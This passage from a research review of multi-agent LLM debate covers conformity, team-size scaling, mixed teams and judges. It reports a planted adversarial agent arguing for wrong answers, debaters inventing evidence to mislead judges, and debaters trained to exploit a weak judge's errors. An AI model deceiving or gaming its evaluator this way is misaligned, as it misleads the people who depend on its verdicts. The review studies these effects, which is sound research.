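Multiplying the probabilities is correct for independent witnesses. Copies of one model that repeat the same mistake add little new evidence, but a reader that follows the formula counts each repetition in full. The effect is milder in the neutral model from *Debate or Vote*, where agents add up answers instead of multiplying probabilities and their average belief stays the same. In both theories, similar agents gain little from talking. However, Estornell and Liu's theorems apply in the limit of very many messages and give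 no precise result for three agents. When there are few messages, a single message that would be extremely unlikely under the wrong concept, such as a valid proof, could still outweigh several weak ones.

One experiment gave GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B eleven messages to read. Some messages gave a randomly chosen target answer, and the rest gave another. The more messages gave the target, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Because the target was chosen at random, its correctness can't explain the pattern. These models are old, though, and agents in most debates read fewer than eleven messages.

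### Agents that agree too readily

Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, a word they first applied to models that flatter their users. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it for debates as putting harmony ahead of the task. They looked at debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right, and counted how many failed to end with every agent right. In debates without a judge, the failure rates were:

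| Agents | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen3-32B | 63% | 82% |
| 3 Qwen3-32B | 32% | 43% |
| 2 Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 86% |
| 3 Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 49% |

If each pair settled on one of its two answers at random, the rate would be 50 percent, so the pairs did worse than chance. This is partly because the measure counts debates that end in disagreement as failures. A group of three that finishes two to one for the right answer counts as a failure, even though its majority vote is correct.

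Three copies of Qwen3-32B debating each other scored 72.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5 percent for a single copy. On CommonsenseQA, three copies did no better than one, and two copies scored 1.9 points lower than one. Yao and colleagues compared debate with single agents but not with a vote among the agents' first answers, so the gain on MMLU-Pro may come from voting.

They then used prompts to set each agent's agreeableness on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. Groups without a judge did worst when all the agents were highly agreeable and best when the group included both types. When a judge decided, the judge's own agreeableness made little difference.

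A debate gains from agents that yield more often to right answers than to wrong ones. Pairing an agent that always yields with one that never does is not enough, because the pair always ends on the stubborn agent's first answer and is exactly as accurate as that agent alone. Two agents that always yield do no better, since in simultaneous rounds they would swap answers forever.

Agents can also be too stubborn. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li) describes some agents that adopt a peer's view uncritically and others that cling to their own earlier output, so a low rate of switching doesn't prove good judgement. Sycophancy can prolong a debate as well as end it early. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang) found that agents need more rounds to reach consensus when they reinforce one another's responses instead of examining them.

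Reading the answers of just two peers can put strong pressure on an agent to conform. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B on difficult mathematics and exam questions. Agents adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5 percent of cases, and the rate was already high when each agent read only two others. It rose further when a higher sampling temperature made the first answers more varied. Each message carried at most about 140 tokens of reasoning, so agents may have had little besides the answer to judge by.

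In the same experiments, on up to 32.3 percent of questions, at least one agent gave the right answer but the team's vote was wrong. Conformity explains only part of that gap, because an agent can also be right by chance. If ten agents guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 94 percent of the time, but their vote would still usually be wrong.

### A scaling law for team size

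If agents influence one another this strongly, larger teams should gain little. Bertalanič and Fortuna put this into a formula in their paper on the Ringelmann effect, named after measurements published in 1913 in which people pulling a rope together each contributed less as the group grew. They assume that the correlation between agents after the discussion depends on the team size N as

ρ = cN^(−β),

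where c sets its level and β how fast it falls as the team grows. The effective number of agents is then

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

The value of β decides what happens in a large team, because the second term of the denominator grows like cN^(1−β):

| β | Effective number in a large team | Example: 100 agents, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stops at the ceiling 1/c | 2.0 |
| between 0 and 1 | grows like N^β / c | 16.8 (β = 0.5) |
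| 1 or more | grows in proportion to N | 66.9 (β = 1) |

Debates among copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers, gave c = 0.57 and a β close to 0. With β set to exactly 0, thirty agents count as

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.57) = 1.71.

Three agents count as 1.40 independent agents and ten as 1.63, and the calculated limit for a team of any size is 1/0.57 = 1.75. By this calculation, going from three agents to thirty adds less than a third of an independent agent. The measured value for thirty agents was 1.79, slightly above the calculated limit.

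The paper's illustration of this case is inconsistent with its fitted curve. The illustration lists efficiencies (N_eff/N) of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for two, three and five agents, but the curve gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.30. The measured value for thirty agents agrees with the curve, so the listed efficiencies are probably wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the formula by fitting it to teams of two, three and five agents and using it to predict results for teams of seven to thirty. The average error was 5.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8 percent for Ministral 8B and 11.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler formula with the same correlation at every team size did nearly as well, with errors of 8.3, 6.6 and 14.1 percent. Their very close fits across 44 combinations of model, task and condition are weaker evidence for the formula than they look, because efficiency must fall roughly as 1/N whenever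 the effective number levels off, and the formula easily fits that decline.

Stronger models had lower ceilings. For Qwen2.5-32B, thirty debating agents counted as 1.24 agents on GSM-Hard, 1.04 on a set of hard MMLU questions (MMLU-Hard) and 1.03 on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with minimal thinking, reached 1.04 on GSM-Hard and 1.10 on GPQA Diamond.

### Messages multiplied by rounds

The same paper derives the ceiling from a simple model of persuasion. Suppose that nearly all agents give the most common answer, and that a dissenter reads k peers in each exchange. Each message for the common answer wins the dissenter over with probability a, independently of the others. The dissenter holds out through one exchange with probability (1 − a)^k, and through τ exchanges with probability (1 − a)^(kτ). Disagreement between pairs of agents shrinks by the same factor, so an initial correlation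 ρ₀ grows to

ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − a)^(kτ).

The final correlation depends on the number of peers read and the number of exchanges only through their product. If ρ₀ is 0.8 and a is 0.05, reading two peers over six exchanges gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.95¹² = 0.89. Reading four peers over three exchanges gives the same result in half as many rounds. Team size has no effect, so a team of a hundred ends up with the same correlation as a team of ten. This means that β is 0 and the effective number has a ceiling.

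The derivation assumes that agents in the majority never leave it and that the most common answer stays the same. This rules out a correct minority convincing a wrong majority, which is what would make a debate worthwhile. The model describes how fast agents reach agreement but can't predict whether they agree on the right answer.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the product rule with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard. Two arrangements with a product of 12 (two peers over six exchanges, four peers over three) ended with correlations of 0.66 and 0.69. Three arrangements with a product of 4 ended between 0.51 and 0.56. The rule was less accurate for a single exchange. On MMLU-Hard, correlations for arrangements with a product of 4 ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, and the single exchange had the highest. The rule was also less accurate on questions where the agents had disagreed widely at first, as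 the derivation would suggest.

These comparisons involved at most four peers per agent, and the rule appears to fail when agents have many more. In fully connected teams of five, 25 percent of the agents outside the first majority had joined it after two exchanges. In teams of thirty, the figure was 41 percent, but it would have been almost 90 percent if every message had acted independently. Most of the effect seems to come from the first few messages supporting an answer, which fits the strong effect of only two peers.

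### Irrelevant messages and self-correction

To find out what the content of peer messages contributes, Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced it in two ways. In one condition, each agent received answers of similar length to other questions. In the other, called self-correction, it received its own previous output in the format of a teammate's message. They then measured how varied the answers were by

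2^H,

where H is the entropy of the team's answers in bits. The result is 1 if all agents give the same answer, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and 30 if thirty agents give thirty different ones. For thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were as follows, with the first column calculated from the fitted curves:

| Test | First answers | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant messages |
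|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 4.7 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

On GSM-Hard, debate removed most of the variety in the agents' answers, while the two substitutes preserved it. The loss therefore comes from reading relevant peer messages, not from revising an answer or reading a longer prompt. On the two multiple-choice tests, the first answers were already nearly identical, so discussion had little variety left to remove. On MMLU-Hard, agreement between agents fell slightly during the debate, from 0.97 to 0.94.

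The loss of variety did not make debate more accurate than self-correction. On GSM-Hard, a single agent solved 10.0 percent of the problems, thirty debating agents solved 26.4 percent, and thirty self-correcting agents solved 28.2 percent. On the other two tests, debate and self-correction were within one point of each other. The gain on GSM-Hard thus comes from taking a second look at the answers, with or without peers.

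That second look may have helped more than usual because the prompt told agents to write the final answer before the reasoning. An agent could not work through a problem before its first answer, and might have done so only when it returned to the question. Messages were also cut to 120 tokens, so agents had little chance to persuade each other on the merits of their arguments.

Agents can give varied answers and still have correlated errors, because they can all get the same question wrong in different ways. On GSM-Hard, the effective number of self-correcting agents was 6.1 when measured by the variety of their answers, but the correlation between their errors was 0.69, which corresponds to only 1.4 independent agents. For debate, the correlation was 0.91, which corresponds to 1.1 independent agents. Varied errors are still useful in a vote, because the right answer can win with few votes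 when the wrong votes are split among many numbers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also adjusted the correlation for question difficulty, which they measured by first-round accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after irrelevant messages. Debate thus made agents succeed and fail together more than question difficulty would explain.

### Telling learning from conformity

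A successful debate should also end in agreement, because agents that find the right answer all give the same one. Suppose the agents in two debates always end up unanimous, but are right on 95 of 100 questions in one debate and 70 in the other. The effective number is 1 in both, because the agents are always right or wrong together. An effective number of 1 means that a further vote would add nothing, whether or not the shared answer is right. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode solved 87.2 percent of MMLU-Hard alone, and five debating copies had an effective number of 1.02. Because the model is so accurate, much of that agreement comes from the copies all being right.

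Splitting unanimity into right and wrong answers is more informative. If agents mainly learned from one another, debate would add more right unanimity than wrong. The results of Bertalanič and Fortuna for thirty agents show the opposite on all three tests:

| Test | Right unanimity, self-correction → debate | Wrong unanimity, self-correction → debate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 9% → 21% | 3% → 26% |
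| MMLU-Hard | 45% → 50% | 24% → 30% |
| GPQA Diamond | 22% → 28% | 35% → 48% |

Unanimous answers are also less reliable after debate than after self-correction. On GSM-Hard, 55 percent of them were wrong after debate, compared with 25 percent after self-correction.

Another test compares how agents respond to right and wrong majorities. An agent that only conforms would join both equally often. In teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, agents with a wrong answer adopted a right majority's answer 79 percent of the time on GSM-Hard, while agents with a right answer adopted a wrong majority's answer 24 percent of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the rates were 89 and 60 percent. The agents therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones, more clearly in mathematics, where a reader can check the steps.

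This learning doesn't necessarily improve the vote, since a wrong agent that joins a right majority only enlarges it. To show that the group benefits, researchers have to count how often right minorities persuade wrong majorities and how often wrong minorities persuade right ones, and compare both counts with a reflection control.

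## Ways to keep agents from making the same mistakes

Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so researchers have tried to vary the agents by running them on different models, giving them personas or starting them from different answers. Researchers have also changed how agents weigh one another's messages, added checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, and assigned agents opposing sides. Any of these might make a team more accurate without making its discussion useful, so the fairest comparison is between the debate and a vote among the same agents.

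### Mixed teams and votes among the same models

In their paper on the Ringelmann effect, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debates in which equal numbers of agents used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. They fitted their scaling law to teams of 3 to 30 agents. In that law, a lower c means more varied answers, and 1/c is the ceiling on the effective number of agents:

| Test | c, Qwen only | c, three models | Ceiling, Qwen only | Ceiling, three models |
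|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Mixing models raised the ceiling but did not remove it. The comparison with Qwen also overstates the benefit of mixing, because copies of Qwen agree unusually often. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-only teams had a c of 0.55 and Ministral-only teams 0.57, so the mixed teams' answers were no more varied than those of either group. On MMLU-Hard, where Llama-only and Ministral-only teams had values between 0.62 and 0.71, mixing did add variety.

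Ferreira and colleagues tested whether mixed teams gain from discussion. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared three-round debates with a vote among nine independent answers, three from each of the same models. The debates averaged 88.4 percent and the votes 89.4 percent, a significant difference of 1.04 points. Debate did better in only 83 of 320 combinations of team and task. On a second set of questions, debate trailed by 0.93 points.

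Both findings can hold because the studies used different baselines. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debates among different models with debates among copies of one model, while Ferreira and colleagues compared debates among different models with votes among different models. The models' first answers already vary, so a vote can use that variety before the agents exchange messages.

In the earlier example, three voters are each right 70 percent of the time and sometimes all copy a single draw, with probability equal to the error correlation ρ. If switching from copies of one model to different models lowers ρ from 0.5 to 0.3, the vote's accuracy rises from 74.2 to 75.9 percent. A debate among the different models that reached 75 percent would beat the vote among copies, but those models would have done better by voting without debate.

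The vote's lead depended on the make-up of the team:

| Team | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.0 |
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.7 |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.6 |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 91.9% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.6 |

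Only the first two differences are statistically significant. When the researchers split the results by task, debate was significantly ahead in one of 20 cases. It led by 2.8 points on MMLU for four-model teams that included the weakest model twice. With so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

A vote can also give better models more weight. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted votes by each model's accuracy on its own, the lead over debate grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points for three-model teams. The same weights worked equally well on new questions. A common formula for yes-or-no questions, log(p / (1 − p)), did worse because it gives a negative weight to any model with an accuracy p below one half. With K options, such a model may still be far better than chance, and the appropriate weight is

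log(p(K − 1) / (1 − p)).

A model that is right 40 percent of the time on four-option questions gets a weight of −0.41 from the first formula and +0.69 from the second.

Different models make partly different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated how many errors a pair of models would avoid if a perfect judge chose the right verdict whenever either model had it. On their error-detection tests, pairs would make 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better model alone. These figures overstate the potential because each verdict is a yes or a no. Pairing a model with random guesses would cut its errors by 50 percent, since half the guesses would be right where the model is wrong.

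Choosing only strong models for a panel may leave little variety to exploit. Laddha and colleagues formed ten juries from their five best judge models, and all ten scored between 88.8 and 89.6 percent. They suggest that panels chosen for dissimilar errors might gain more, but nobody knows in advance which questions each model will get wrong.

### What weak members cost

Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams were more accurate when their members were stronger. Debates among three strong models averaged 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 87.0 percent for three mid-strength models and 75.6 percent for three weak ones. Only the all-strong teams did significantly better with debate than with a vote, by 0.4 points. Debate trailed voting the most, by 2.9 points, in teams of one mid-strength and two weak models.

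Adding an agent that errs independently may not help if that agent is too inaccurate. Suppose two agents are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a third agent, whose errors are independent of theirs, is right 50 percent of the time. In a majority vote, the third agent matters only when the first two disagree, and then it is right half the time. The team is therefore right 80 percent of the time, however strongly the first two agents' errors are correlated. In the copying example, three copies of the 80 percent model would be right 84.8 percent of the time, even with a ρ of 0.5.

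Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus* reports a severe case in which a mixed team of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.7 percent on GSM-Hard after debate, while a team of only Qwen agents scored 58.8 percent. The pattern was similar when agents corrected their own answers without reading peer messages, so the weaker model's own answers probably caused much of the loss. Across two pairs of models, the mixed team did worse than a team of only the better model in six of eight comparisons. Li and colleagues likewise found that mixed teams only occasionally beat the best single-model team.

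Discussion can do further harm if the stronger agent yields to the weaker one. In error-detection tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o mini alone had an F2 score of 82.2 and Mistral Small alone had 55.0. The pair scored 75.0 after debating to reach a consensus.

Pooling several weak models can still be worthwhile. In 19 combinations of team and task, debates among weak and middling models beat the team's best member by at least ten points. The average improvement in these cases was 13.5 points with debate, but 16.4 with voting.

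### One honest outsider

The most favourable evidence for mixed teams comes from *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, which measured how replacing one copy with a different model affects revisions. The table counts changes after the first exchange. A "wrong change" is any change that ends on a wrong answer, including one from a wrong answer to another, so the category is broader than harmful flips:

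| Team and test | Answers changed | Wrong changes, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Llama 3.1 70B, hard MATH problems | 12% | 89% |
| 2 Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b, same problems | 42% | 35% |
| 3 GPT-4.1, hard MATH problems | 18% | 74% |
| 2 GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, same problems | 21% | 59% |
| 3 Llama 1B, GSM8K | 38% | 84% |
| 2 Llama 1B and Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 43% | 75% |

With the Llama 3.1 70B agents, adding the outsider mainly led to more corrections. Changes to a right answer rose from 1.3 to 27.3 percent of all responses, while changes to a wrong answer rose only from 11.0 to 14.8 percent. By the last round, the agents' accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 42 percent in the team of copies.

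This is strong evidence that agents can learn from a different model, but it doesn't show that variety is the cause, because the outsider may simply be better at these problems. Testing an outsider from another model family that is only as accurate as the Llama agents would separate the two explanations. The reported comparison also lacks a vote over the mixed team's first answers, which might have captured part of the gain without any discussion.

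The same influence can also spread errors. When the experimenters told gpt-oss-120b to argue for a wrong answer, 90 percent of answer changes were wrong and accuracy fell to 22 percent. They also tested whether adding an honest agent running a different model protects a team with a hostile member. With one hostile Llama agent, the honest agents lost a right answer on 31 percent of the questions they had all answered correctly at first. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llama agents, this fell to 6 percent. But the 6 percent figure counts gpt-oss-120b as an honest agent, so part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b keeping its own right answers rather than from better protection for the remaining honest Llama agent.

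Training agents for debate may matter more than mixing different models. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, a mixed team of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B agents without debate training averaged 52.4 percent. The best team in the comparison, which used only Qwen3-4B and had three of its five agents trained for debate, averaged 56.9 percent.

### Personas and temperature

A persona is a character that the prompt tells an agent to adopt. It costs almost nothing, since all agents can still run on one model. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and measured how different a team's personas were in the model's own internal representation. The pairwise similarities form a matrix S, and the team's diversity is its determinant, det(S). For two personas with similarity s, this is

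1 − s²,

which gives 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5. For each model, the researchers ranked all 19,600 possible teams of three and tested 11 of them, from the most similar to the most varied. Compared with a debate without personas, the two extremes changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Task | Near-identical personas | Most varied personas |
|---|---|---|
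| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Even near-identical personas lowered accuracy, so the loss can't come from agents being too different to understand one another. More varied personas recovered part of the loss, but they didn't make the agents' first answers disagree more, so they didn't provide the intended independence.

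Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role uses capacity that small models need for the task. The loss was smaller in stronger models, which fits this explanation. The length of the persona description accounted for less than 9 percent of the differences between personas. But the near-identical teams consisted of evaluators fixated on a single measure, so the content of those roles may have caused some of the harm. The experiment also didn't test roles chosen to suit the task. Individual models reacted very differently. With the most varied personas, Ministral 3 8B fell from 96 to 54 percent on arithmetic, while Phi-4 rose from 66 to 93.

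Varying the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, made no measurable difference. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes among samples that all used a temperature of 1.0 with votes among samples spread between 0.5 and 1.0. Over 23 models and four tasks, the spread lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. This shows that the spread doesn't improve the first answers, but the test didn't include debates, so it doesn't show how the spread affects discussion.

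### Varied first answers and confidence scores

A program can select answers that disagree to start a debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a model wrote ten candidate answers to each question, and the debate began with five of them, which a program picked to include as many different results as possible. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose that six of ten candidate answers to the concert problem are 40, the right answer, and the other four are 38, 42, 57.6 and 60. A vote among all ten would choose 40. The program would instead pick each answer once, so the debate would start with one right answer out of five, and the agents would have to recognise it on its merits.

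With this selection, the share of questions on which at least one of Qwen's five starting answers was right rose from 79 to 91 percent, while the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures cover the same questions, nearly three quarters of the added answers must have been right, which is surprisingly high for answers that a random set of five had missed.

The second method adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. Models tend to overstate their confidence, so the researchers trained them with a reward that, apart from scaling, is

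z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w),

where w is the stated confidence as a fraction, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time earns −0.67 on average if it states 0.6, but −0.98 if it states 0.9. Honest scores therefore pay best. The training also rewarded right answers, so that agents would learn to use their peers' scores.

Reliable scores can break the balance in the neutral model of debate, in which expected belief stays the same. Take the agent with weights of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one. It reads one message, which is right with probability 0.7, and adds the message's confidence instead of a full count. If right messages carry a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, its expected belief becomes

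0.7 × 7.8/10.8 + 0.3 × 7/10.5 = 0.706,

slightly above the original 0.7. If both kinds of message carried the same confidence, it would stay at 0.7.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Trained, no scores" means that agents learned to pick the best answer from their peers' messages without confidence scores:

| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GPQA |
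|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 90.8 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 31.6 |
| Varied first answers | 92.0 | 74.3 | 33.4 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 |
| Varied answers, trained, no scores | 89.3 | 75.2 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| Varied answers, trained scores | 93.2 | 76.9 | 36.1 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

Selecting varied answers usually improved on ordinary debate, but for both models it scored below the vote on MMLU. Adding trained confidence scores beat the vote in all six columns. With Llama, training without the scores did almost as well, so most of that gain seems to come from the training. The scores mattered more with Qwen.

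The comparison also favours the new method, which generates 30 answers per question (five from each of five agents, plus five rejected candidates), while the vote used five answers from the untrained model. A vote among 30 answers from the trained model, weighted by its confidence scores, would show whether the discussion added anything.

### Hiding who wrote a message

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues removed the labels that mark an answer as the agent's own or a peer's. They ran debates among five copies of a model, with each agent reading one peer's answer. When the two disagreed, the researchers measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

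To separate bias from belief, they extended the neutral model so that an agent can weight its own answer and its peer's differently. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 5 on each of two answers, then adds 1 for its own answer and 3 for its peer's. It adopts the peer's answer with probability 8/14, or 57 percent, and otherwise keeps its own. If it added the same weight to both, each outcome would have a probability of 50 percent. Without labels, copies of one model should on average adopt a peer's answer as often as they keep their own, because neither copy has better grounds for its answer.

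The measurements came close to this prediction. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80 percent of disagreements on medical exam questions and kept its own in 19 percent. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. The labels made agents more likely to follow their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B, which was more likely to keep its own answers when they were labeled as its own.

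This seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' label-swapping experiment, in which models gave more weight to text labelled as their own. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The two experiments used different prompts. Batra and colleagues also measured which answer a model leaned towards, while Choi and colleagues counted final answers. The effect of a label may therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

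Hiding the labels reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3 percent less often, and from a wrong answer to a peer's right one 14.9 percent less often.

Making messages anonymous requires no training and adds no tokens, but it can help only where agents disagree, so it can't correct a mistake that all copies share from the start. It may also work less well in mixed teams if agents can recognise their own model's style.

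### Checks from outside the models

A calculation, a program run or a search of the source text can reveal a mistake that all agents share. In the concert problem, adding 20 percent to 38 gives 45.6, not 48, so a calculator can show that the answer is wrong even if three agents agree on it.

A test can be a better check than another copy of the model because it is more independent of the team. Suppose 20 percent of the team's unanimous answers are wrong, and a test rejects 80 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Then 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04) = 95 percent of the answers that pass are right, up from 80 percent without the test. If another copy of the model checked the answers instead, and also rejected 5 percent of right answers but accepted 90 percent of the team's shared mistakes, only 81 percent of the answers that pass would be right.

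There is little evidence from debates. Chen and colleagues' collaborative debates include a check that exposes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or misread. The agents in these debates also received different instructions, so the debates' advantage over voting can't be attributed to the quotation check alone.

Running code against tests would be a stricter check if someone other than the agents wrote the tests. If a copy of the same model writes them, the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the program and its tests. Ferreira and colleagues did not test code generation but list it as a next step. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that the correlation between agents' first answers sets the upper limit on performance, but they name systems with a separate verifier as a possible challenge to this theory. A comparison of debate with voting would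 also have to apply the same check to both, since a program can test independent answers just as well as debated ones.

### Assigned sides and a judge

If each answer has an agent that must argue for it, the team can't agree too early. But the judge then decides the result, and may be wrong or easily misled.

Chen and colleagues explain the problem with a "cheap talk" game, in which debaters can send any message, true or false, without penalty. A debater rewarded only for winning can give an equally confident speech whether its side is right or wrong. If a message is equally likely in both cases, it shouldn't change the judge's odds. A perfect judge would then ignore the debate and do no worse than without it. This is a worst case. Competition can produce useful messages, but the incentive to win doesn't guarantee them.

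Real judges did much worse than the theory's perfect judge. In the competitive error-detection debates, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.1 with GPT-4o mini as judge, far below what GPT-4o mini scored alone, and 71.0 with Llama as judge. In a single run, a debate between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 24.9 with GPT-4o mini as judge. The judges missed many real mistakes after debaters invented evidence or made overconfident claims.

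Assigning sides also forces one agent to argue against the right answer even when both have already reached it. Chen and colleagues got better results when they held these debates only where the agents' first verdicts differed, but collaborative debate still did better.

Judges respond very differently to the same kind of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate:

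| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. People gained the most, but they started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended only somewhat above it. About half of them held a false belief about the topic, by design. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so they had less to gain.

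Hearing both sides offers some protection against a single persuasive but mistaken adviser. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned one adviser did not improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate. A confidently wrong adviser sharply lowered the judges' accuracy. Two-sided debates were more robust, but the order of speakers and the strength of the debating models still affected the verdicts.

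Earlier results suggest that a judge gains most when the debaters have information or skills it lacks. Carro and colleagues cite two such studies. In Khan and colleagues (2024), debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. In Elasky and colleagues (2026), debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. If the judge and debaters all run on the same model, the judge is likely to share the debaters' mistakes.

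Training debaters to win can make the problem worse. In another 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. A varied jury might be harder to exploit, so Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges. They gave about half the judges a false belief in advance, which kept accuracy near 50 percent.

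Average accuracy among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent after discussion, a drop that could be due to chance. In seven-member panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy significantly, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right verdict more often than a wrong one (16.5 against 8.6 percent). In the mixed panels, they gave up a wrong verdict more often than a right one (27.8 against 11.1 percent).

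This is one of the few results in which a mixed group gained from discussion itself. The varied judges also had different demographic personas, so the gain may not come entirely from using different models. Carro and colleagues tested voting only in panels of copies of the same model, where it did better than a discussion that had to end in consensus. They did not compare the varied panels' discussions with a vote among the same judges. Most of the mixed debates that Ferreira and colleagues studied did not beat such a vote.

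## Deciding when to debate and when to stop

Debate changes nothing on many questions, because the agents agree from the start or a vote among their first answers is already right. Skipping those questions and ending other debates early could save most of the cost. To do this, a program has to judge whether further rounds will help without knowing the right answer. Most programs rely on the agents' agreement or confidence, but both can be high when the answer is wrong.

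### What each round adds

When Ferreira and colleagues let ten mixed teams debate for up to five rounds, nearly all of the gain came with the first exchange, in round two. The later rounds affected each task differently:

| Rounds | Average | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 74.1% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 98.3% | 93.2% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
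| 3 | 87.4% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 99.2% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 78.6% |

On GSM8K, accuracy kept rising slowly, while on CommonsenseQA the later rounds lowered accuracy by more than the second round had raised it. Teams of weak models gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5 to 74.2 percent, and then lost part of that gain.

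The later rounds also use the most tokens. With the 200-token question and 500-token answers from the earlier example, three agents that keep the full transcript use 8,700 tokens in two rounds and 55,500 in five. A fixed limit of two rounds avoids most of this increase without needing a signal for when to stop. Papers on stopping rules usually compare them with debates of five or ten rounds, which makes the savings look larger than they would against a two-round debate or a vote.

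### Rules that count votes

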